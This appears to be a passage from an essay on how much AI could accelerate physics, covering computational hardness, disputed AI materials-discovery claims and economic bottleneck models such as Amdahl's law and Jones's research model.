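When the equations are known, a computer can often tell whether one answer is better than another. Physicists usually want to find a material's ground state, the quantum state with the lowest energy. For any guess ψ,

⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ E₀

The left side is the energy of the guess, calculated from the known equation (H), and E₀ is the true lowest energy. No guess can have an energy below E₀, so a lower energy is always closer to the right answer. An AI can therefore make millions of guesses and keep improving without new measurements, as AI did at Go.

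Experiments can also be quick enough to refute a false claim within weeks, whereas a false claim about particles at the Planck scale could survive for centuries. In July 2023 a group in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories could make it in a few days with an ordinary furnace. By mid-August they had traced the apparent loss of resistance to an impurity and found that purified crystals were insulators.

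Nor does underdetermination matter as much, since engineers can use a battery that works without knowing which theory of it is right.

### Fifty particles and three hundred

The known equations can still be impossible to solve exactly. If each particle has only two possible states, such as spin up or spin down, two particles have four combinations (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three have eight, and N have 2^N. A quantum state can include all the combinations at once, so describing it exactly takes one number for each.

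| Particles | Numbers needed | What storing them would take |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 18 petabytes, more than the memory of the largest supercomputers |
| 300 | 2 × 10^90 | Ten billion numbers for every atom in the observable universe |

Each extra particle doubles the list, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only ten more particles. A grain of sand contains more than 10^18 atoms. No amount of intelligence would let a computer store the list for that many particles, but physicists may not need all of it.

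### Adding up numbers that nearly cancel

Physicists can sample the list rather than use all of it, as a pollster asks a thousand voters instead of everyone. This method, called quantum Monte Carlo, works very well for particles called bosons, and for some magnets, where every contribution to the total is positive.

Electrons are fermions, so their quantum state changes sign when two of them swap places. This makes some contributions to a calculation positive and others negative, and the two kinds almost cancel. A small random error in either can then be larger than the answer, a difficulty called the sign problem.

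Let s be the average sign of a contribution, which would be 1 if all of them were positive. For N particles it shrinks as

s = e^(−aN)

where a depends on the material and grows as the temperature falls. Reaching an accuracy of 1% takes about 10,000 / s² samples. Suppose that a is 0.1 (an invented value) and a computer takes a billion samples a second. With 100 particles it would need about an hour and twenty minutes. With 200 it would need about 75,000 years.

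A clever enough method might avoid this, but probably not in every case. Troyer and Wiese proved in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* that a general solution to the sign problem would also solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. One such problem is Denef and Douglas's search for a suitable cosmological constant in string theory.

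Troyer and Wiese's proof starts with a spin glass, a grid of tiny magnets in which some neighbouring pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. Deciding whether any arrangement has an energy below a given value is one of the hardest problems in NP. Troyer and Wiese rewrote the spin glass as a quantum system that is hard to simulate only because of its signs. If every sign were positive, the system would become an ordinary magnet, which physicists can simulate easily. A fast method that worked for all sign problems would therefore also solve the spin glass problem and every other problem in NP quickly, so such a method almost certainly doesn't exist.

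This does not make every system of electrons hard. Troyer and Wiese point out that physicists have already solved the sign problem for some models. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) adds that there may be no simple test to tell hard systems from easy ones.

### A question that no computer can always answer

For some questions about materials, no algorithm can give the answer in every case, however long it runs. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved this in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* for the question of whether a system has a spectral gap, which is a difference between the lowest energy it can have and the next lowest. A small enough disturbance cannot excite a system with a gap, and if the gap closes, the system may be changing from one phase to another.

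Their proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Cubitt and colleagues designed a grid of quantum particles whose ground state contains a record of a computer running a program. If the program stops, the record gains a little energy. They arranged many copies of the computer across the grid so that these small amounts add up. The system then has a gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. Anyone who could always tell whether there is a gap could therefore solve the halting problem, which even a superintelligence cannot do.

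The theorem concerns infinite grids, but every real material is finite. It still matters in practice, because physicists usually simulate small samples and assume that larger ones behave the same way. In some of the theorem's models, however, a gap suddenly appears or disappears at a size that nobody can calculate in advance.

Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial, with an enormous number of possible states for each particle, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the models. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that it does not survive one such change in a later version of the construction, where the particles form a chain. If an arbitrarily small energy is added to one of the states each particle can have, a computer can determine whether there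 is a spectral gap by checking chains up to a certain length. The original construction, which uses a grid, may behave differently, but real materials always have small imperfections, so this is a reason to doubt that undecidability matters much in a laboratory.

*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives a procedure that produces ever tighter upper limits on the gap, and proves that no general algorithm can do the same for lower limits. Physicists could therefore use a general method to rule out any gap that is too large, but not always to prove that a gap exists. They have still proved this for particular models. The open half of the Yang–Mills problem is also a question about a gap, but these theorems don't imply that the question has no answer.

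### Approximations that work

Physicists rarely need an exact answer. *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010) suggests asking how much work it takes to calculate an energy to within a chosen error, such as 0.1 or 0.01 electronvolts, an accuracy that matters in chemistry.

The most widely used approximation is density functional theory. The full quantum state of 100 electrons depends on 300 coordinates, three for each electron. Density functional theory works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three. In principle this loses nothing, but nobody knows the exact formula for the energy in terms of the density, so physicists use approximate ones. Smidt notes that the standard versions have known faults, such as underestimating band gaps, which determine whether a material conducts electricity.

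Neural networks can learn to imitate these calculations. According to Smidt, they are almost as accurate and far faster, so physicists can simulate thousands of times more atoms or much longer periods. But they also reproduce the errors of the underlying theory. Better formulas for the energy would help everyone who uses the theory, and finding them requires thought and computing but no new equipment.

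The worst cases may also matter less in nature, because a material has to find its ground state by physical processes. Real spin glasses usually get stuck in some other state, so knowing their ground state would not tell physicists much about how they behave. When a material settles quickly, physicists can sometimes build a copy and measure it instead of doing the calculation. Troyer and Wiese suggested arranging very cold atoms in a grid of laser light to imitate electrons in a solid, and several laboratories now do this.

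### Forty years of high-temperature superconductivity

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a cuprate, a copper-based ceramic, at a temperature that the 1957 theory of superconductivity could not easily explain. Some cuprates superconduct above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, and physicists still don't agree on why.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, used language models to read almost 18,000 of the most cited papers on superconductors of all kinds. They sorted the explanations of superconductivity into nine groups and found 5,446 papers that gave some support to at least one, with an average of 1.8 per paper. The most popular explanations involve magnetic fluctuations, vibrations of the atoms, and the repulsion between electrons. Cheng and colleagues say the lack of consensus does not come from a lack of data,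 but they also stress that decisive measurements are hard to obtain. The results of many common experiments fit several explanations, and more revealing experiments are rarer.

There may also be more literature than any newcomer can absorb. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues tested whether AI could help with this. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about cuprates, and six AI systems answered them. Experts then graded the answers for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence, without knowing which system had written each one.

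The two systems that drew on a selected library of 1,726 experimental papers did better than the four that searched the web, but all six had serious weaknesses. When asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero, the systems gave at best only a few of the ten kinds of evidence the experts expected. They missed relevant papers in the library that did not use the phrase "quantum critical point". They also repeated early claims that later experiments had overturned, and they could not get information from graphs that the text did not describe.

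The answers date from December 2024, so the scores are very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study is more useful as a description of the task. An AI that had mastered all 1,726 papers, including the graphs, might notice that two experiments conflict or that an old result rules out a new theory. No human newcomer could read so much so carefully. Such an AI would be a good test of whether the existing data already contain the answer.

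Other physicists are trying to calculate the answer, often with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites on a square grid. Hopping has an energy scale t, and two electrons on the same site have an extra energy U. Despite these simple rules, physicists disagree about the ground state when an eighth of the electrons are missing, as in many cuprates. The electrons might form a superconductor, or stripes of magnetism and charge, or both.

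*Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model* (Chen, Gray and colleagues, October 2026) reported the most accurate simulations so far. The simulations used neural networks to represent the quantum state and ran on as many as 1,024 graphics processors. Claude Code wrote parts of the software. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two, so a grid of 256 sites has up to 4^256 arrangements, or about 10^154, which is far too many for an exact calculation. Yet the approximate energies for this grid were all within 0.3% of the best estimate of the exact value.

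It was still not quite accurate enough to settle which state has the lowest energy. On the 256-site grid, a superconducting state was lowest, by 0.0003t per site. On a grid of 1,024 sites, stripes without superconductivity were lowest, by 0.0006t. Chen and colleagues conclude that stripes are the ground state of the simplest model, with a superconducting state only slightly higher in energy. But these differences are smaller than the likely error in the energies, which is up to about 0.002t.

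The choice of neural network also affects the result. Networks built around pairs of electrons tended to find superconductivity, and one built on a different principle found stripes. The disagreement is worse when electrons can also hop diagonally, which is more realistic. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) found superconductivity alongside stripes, but Chen and colleagues found that superconductivity was weak or absent. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026), a review, notes that several groups have reached similar energies in this case without agreeing on the state.

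A superintelligence could probably settle the Hubbard model, since the model's rules are complete and a candidate ground state with a lower energy is always better. To explain cuprates, physicists would also need to compare the model's predictions with real crystals, because it leaves out atomic vibrations and the differences between cuprates. They could do that in existing laboratories, so the wait should be much shorter than in quantum gravity.

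### New materials and robot laboratories

Researchers have usually found new materials by guessing a recipe, trying it and measuring the result. In November 2023, two papers in *Nature* suggested that AI could do most of this. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals and classed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products with X-rays. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

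Chemists soon disputed both claims. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's crystals and found little evidence that any were new, credible and useful at once. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought it had probably made a known compound in about two-thirds of its supposed successes. The predicted crystal had two metals in a regular pattern, while the known one had the same metals mixed at random. The two can produce almost the same X-ray data.

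Similar confusion has happened since. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, which generates designs for crystals with chosen properties. A laboratory made one of the crystals, and its stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that it appeared to be a disordered compound first reported in 1972. Even if the material was old, its stiffness was close to the target, so MatterGen's method may still be useful.

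Better analysis could have prevented most of these mistakes, because the X-ray data were already there. A superintelligence would be less likely to make them, and could also predict disorder. But it would still need furnaces to make the materials, and at A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try GNoME's 380,000 best candidates. A thousand such laboratories could do it in less than four months. People can build many of them at once, and unlike the parts of a collider, each is useful as soon as it works.

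Companies are now investing heavily in such laboratories. Periodic Labs, whose founders include one of GNoME's lead researchers, raised $300 million in 2025. That December, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain. It was due to open in 2026 and would look for superconductors, among other things. The technology works best on narrow tasks with a clear goal, such as adjusting a recipe until a particle glows in the right colour.

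Smidt is more cautious about AI that plans and runs whole experiments, which "always feels five or ten years away". Laboratories and instruments have to be redesigned for machines, which is slow and expensive, and the instruments often break. Better AI would help with the planning sooner than with the repairs. Some tests are also inherently slow. A new solar cell may have to last 25 years on a roof. Engineers can age it faster with heat and strong light, but they have to check that this causes the same damage as normal use.

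### What is fusion research waiting for?

Fusion power would come from joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Physicists know the nuclear reactions and the basic equations of plasma. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

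AI already helps control the plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a controller that shaped the plasma in a real machine, and in 2024 a Princeton-led group used AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. A superintelligence might also find much better magnet designs and plasma shapes.

But engineers still lack some essential measurements. They need to see how a plasma behaves when fusion supplies most of its heat for minutes at a time, which requires large new machines. They also need to know how well a reactor's walls will withstand years of fast neutrons, and no existing source produces enough neutrons of the right energy to test this. And a reactor has to make its own tritium, which is scarce because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A plant with a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more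 than the world's civilian stock, and nobody has shown that a reactor can replace what it burns.

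## How much faster would physics go if thinking were free?

If thinking took no time, a 30-year experiment that includes five years of thinking would still take 25 years. A theory project that is 95% thinking could finish in a twentieth of the time. How much AI speeds up physics therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on whether AI can also shorten the rest.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

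In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes studying this by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He is applying the economic concept of marginal return, which is the extra output from a little more of one thing when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes.

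He lists five things that can hold back even very intelligent researchers:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Experiments take time, and many have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Researchers may not have enough data.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every week, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only three weeks.
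- People impose limits through laws, habits and institutions.
- The laws of physics impose others. Erasing a bit of information, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where physicists have invented many theories but have too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. His doubt is compatible with the prediction of Kaplan, his co-founder at Anthropic, that AI will write papers as good as Witten's, because physicists could have thousands of such papers without knowing which of them describe nature.

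Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. AI might invent a faster kind of experiment or help build the instrument that supplies the missing data. He thinks intelligence will increasingly make it possible to work round the other limits, though they may never disappear and physical laws will not change. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objects that Amodei still takes the limits too seriously, because nobody can be confident that a bottleneck cannot be bypassed.

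In biology, Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR immune system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

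Some discoveries in physics are delayed because nobody thinks to look for them. Chemists had been making magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it becomes a superconductor at a surprisingly high temperature. Anyone with a sample and suitable cooling equipment could have found this out decades earlier. By contrast, finding the Higgs boson required a collider.

### Amdahl's law

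A rule from computing puts numbers on this. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning works for research. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and that AI makes the thinking s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The project therefore goes faster by a factor of

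1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

As s grows without bound, p/s shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For the 30-year experiment, p is 5/30, so the limit is 1.2. For the theory project, p is 0.95 and the limit is 20.

| How much faster AI makes the thinking | Length of the 30-year experiment | Speed-up of the experiment | Speed-up of the theory project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 27.5 years | 1.09 | 1.9 |
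| 10 times | 25.5 years | 1.18 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 25.05 years | 1.20 | 17 |
| No limit | 25 years | 1.20 | 20 |

Once the experiment's thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further would save almost no time. Halving the other 25 years would help far more. Even with no faster thinking, it would cut the experiment to 17.5 years, a speed-up of 1.7. A superintelligence could therefore help most by finding quicker ways to build and run the apparatus.

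Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies Amdahl's law to whole fields, using rough guesses of how much of the work AI could speed up. In pure mathematics the share might be 90%, which would make the field at most 10 times faster. In commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators, the share might be 30%, which would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times. Duraisamy cautions that these shares could change if AI finds ways to do the physical work differently.

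Recent work in mathematics suggests how fast a field can move when computers do both the thinking and the checking. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy certain rules, with 126 entries, one for each version of the rules. Between January and 7 October 2026, researchers set 192 new records across 80 of the entries. These records coincided with the arrival of better AI systems, although DeBardeleben does not claim that those systems caused all of them.

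DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects a different pattern where scientists need experiments. In one imagined project, AI agents propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment and use simulations to narrow them down to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make and has enough instrument time to measure two. DeBardeleben accepts that better AI would also choose the six more wisely, but reasoning could not give it the result of a measurement that nobody has made.

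Amdahl's law applies when researchers want the same result sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) mentions an alternative, Gustafson's law, in which people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. If thinking were 100 times faster, the physicists could do 500 years' worth in the experiment's first five years and compare thousands of designs. They would still wait 30 years for the result, but they might learn much more from it.

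### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, has a more general model in which researchers can also move money between tasks. The model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), has three main quantities. γ is the share of research tasks that AI and other machines perform, and M is how good those machines are at them. θ sets the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how much a weak result in one task holds back the whole project.

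θ determines which kind of average combines the tasks' outputs. Suppose that a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI makes one of them infinitely productive. With an ordinary average (θ = 1), the project's output becomes infinite. With a harmonic mean (θ = −1), it only doubles. If θ is minus infinity, the weakest task alone determines the output, which stays at 1. Jones summarizes this in a talk as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" (San Francisco Fed transcript, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026).

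For a fixed budget D, Jones finds that the best possible rate of progress is proportional to

D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

where b = θ/(θ − 1) and θ is negative. Here w/H is the cost of one unit of work by people (their wage divided by their productivity), and μ/M is the same for machines.

If people do everything, γ is zero and the bottom of the fraction is simply w/H. If machines do a share γ of the tasks and are infinitely good at them, μ/M is zero and the bottom becomes (1 − γ)^(1/b) × w/H. Since 1/b = 1 − 1/θ, unlimited AI could speed up all-human research by at most

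(1 − γ)^−(1 − 1/θ)

| Share of tasks AI performs (γ) | Ceiling if θ = −1 | Ceiling as θ approaches minus infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

The ceiling of 100 is the product of two factors of ten. When AI does 90% of the tasks for free, researchers can spend their whole budget on the other 10%, ten times as much as before. The second factor comes from the harmonic mean, in which plenty of output in some tasks partly makes up for a shortage in others. When θ is minus infinity, nothing can make up for a shortage, so only the first factor remains.

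Jones's own examples start from research as it is now. He assumes that machines already do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending, and that θ is −1.

| What machines become infinitely good at | Most that research could speed up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those tasks and 25% of what people do now | 4 times |
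| Those tasks and 90% of what people do now | 225 times |

The last figure, 225, matches the formula for the ceiling. People would be left with 5% of all tasks, which limits research to 400 times the speed of all-human research. On Jones's assumptions, existing machines already make research 1.78 times faster than people working alone, and 400 divided by 1.78 is 225. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of what people do now, however well it did those tasks.

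But the machines in these examples include telescopes and particle accelerators. Even an infinitely intelligent AI would not necessarily make an accelerator infinitely productive, and Jones names particle physics as a field that might speed up only modestly. Suppose AI cannot improve the apparatus that does half of the machine tasks. With everything else as in the last example, Jones's equation gives a ceiling of 18 instead of 225. Even if AI took over everything people do, the ceiling would be only 36.

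All these results depend heavily on θ. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1. But they compared teams of different people, so their estimate describes how colleagues' abilities combine and may not describe how thinking combines with equipment. A brilliant physicist can probably make up for a weak colleague more easily than for a missing telescope, so bottlenecks in experimental physics may be stronger than the estimate suggests.

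Jones also argues from history. Telescopes improved on human eyesight almost infinitely, yet astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because without telescopes, astronomers would not know there was dark matter to explain. His comparison with computers is better. Over five decades, the number of calculations computers could do per dollar rose by a factor of about 10^17, while the productivity of the whole economy only tripled.

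### Can money buy time?

Jones's model suits the parts of physics where more money gets results sooner. Salaries account for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If AI and robots did all the human work for free, a typical laboratory could spend three times as much on equipment. It could then make three times as many new materials in a year, or record three times as many rare particle events.

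Money can't shorten other waits, such as the wait for the next nearby supernova. Some work also has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. Better tools might shorten these steps, but someone has to develop the tools first.

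Suppose again that AI does 90% of the tasks perfectly but that, unlike in Jones's model, spending more on the other 10% does not speed them up. The ceiling then falls by a factor of ten, from 100 to 10 if θ is −1 and from 10 to 1 if θ is minus infinity. A ceiling of 1 means that unlimited intelligence would not speed up the research at all.

Jones also assumes that prices stay the same. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory spent its savings on the same rare materials and specialised magnets, those would become more expensive. And his figures describe only the initial speed-up. If discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out, progress will slow again.

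One kind of data shortage should be easier to fix. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that scientists publish results late and often leave out failed experiments, so AI systems cannot learn from much of the existing evidence. Laboratories could release these records without building anything. This would help most in fields such as materials science, where thousands of small groups run similar experiments and don't hear about most of each other's failures.

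### A century of progress in a decade?

The most detailed optimistic forecast is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought. It argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

They estimate that total research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, but they estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. Even if that growth slowed to fivefold a year once AI matched all human researchers combined, effort would rise about ten-million-fold in ten years.

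In this calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse first treat research as pure thinking. They then allow for experiments and equipment by assuming that effort has to grow 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin.

Under Amdahl's law, more thinking can't make up for slow experiments. Research can become ten times faster only if the steps that AI can't shorten take up no more than 10% of the time now. If they take up 20%, research can become at most five times faster, whether research effort grows ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold.

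MacAskill and Moorhouse have good replies. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing and designing the most useful experiments. It could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually build robots to run the others. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. Even if high-energy physics and medicine made no progress, enough advances in fields like mathematics and computer science could add up to a century's worth of progress.

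That last argument depends on how one averages the speedups across fields. Suppose nine equally important fields go 12 times faster and a tenth does not speed up. The ordinary average is 10.9, which is enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the harmonic mean is only 5.7. Jones thinks something closer to the harmonic mean applies to the economy, because people need many different things and the slowest to improve hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and economic growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

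The average speedup across fields matters less for fundamental physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect high-energy physics to speed up less than most fields, because its experiments are slow and expensive. Their whole forecast could be right and physicists could still be waiting for a collider in 2040.

### Is there a limit to intelligence itself?

Other sceptics doubt that AI can become much more intelligent than people. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He sees intelligence as a measure of efficiency, which has a maximum, and thinks that the cleverest people may not be very far from it. The economics writer Noah Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier, pointing out that any set of data contains limited information, so even a perfect mind could learn only so much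 from it.

AI's success in mathematics is evidence against the strongest version of this view. In 2026, for example, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. Chollet could reply that AI succeeds through its speed and memory, which he agrees are far better than ours. But the pace of physics hardly depends on whether an AI is cleverer or only faster, since a calculation that takes two days instead of two years is just as useful either way.

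Smith also thinks AI could transform science even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. Companies can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. It might also learn to use patterns too complicated for anyone to understand, which Smith suggests may exist in plasmas and turbulent air. If so, AI could help engineers control a fusion reactor without giving physicists a theory they could put in a textbook.

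In Amdahl's formula, a limit on AI's abilities would cap s, the factor by which AI speeds up thinking. A shortage of data or apparatus lowers p, the share of the work that faster thinking can speed up. If AI could make thinking at most ten times faster, a tighter limit than Chollet proposes, the theory project's speed-up would fall from 20 to 6.9, but the 30-year experiment's would fall only from 1.20 to 1.18.

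MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore differ from most sceptics in what they assume about p. They expect AI to find substitutes for most slow experiments, or ways to run them much faster, while Jones expects many of the bottlenecks to remain. The optimists need only assume that AI keeps improving for theory and simulation, but for experiments in fundamental physics they also have to assume that it can shorten decades of building and measurement, which it has not yet done for any large machine.
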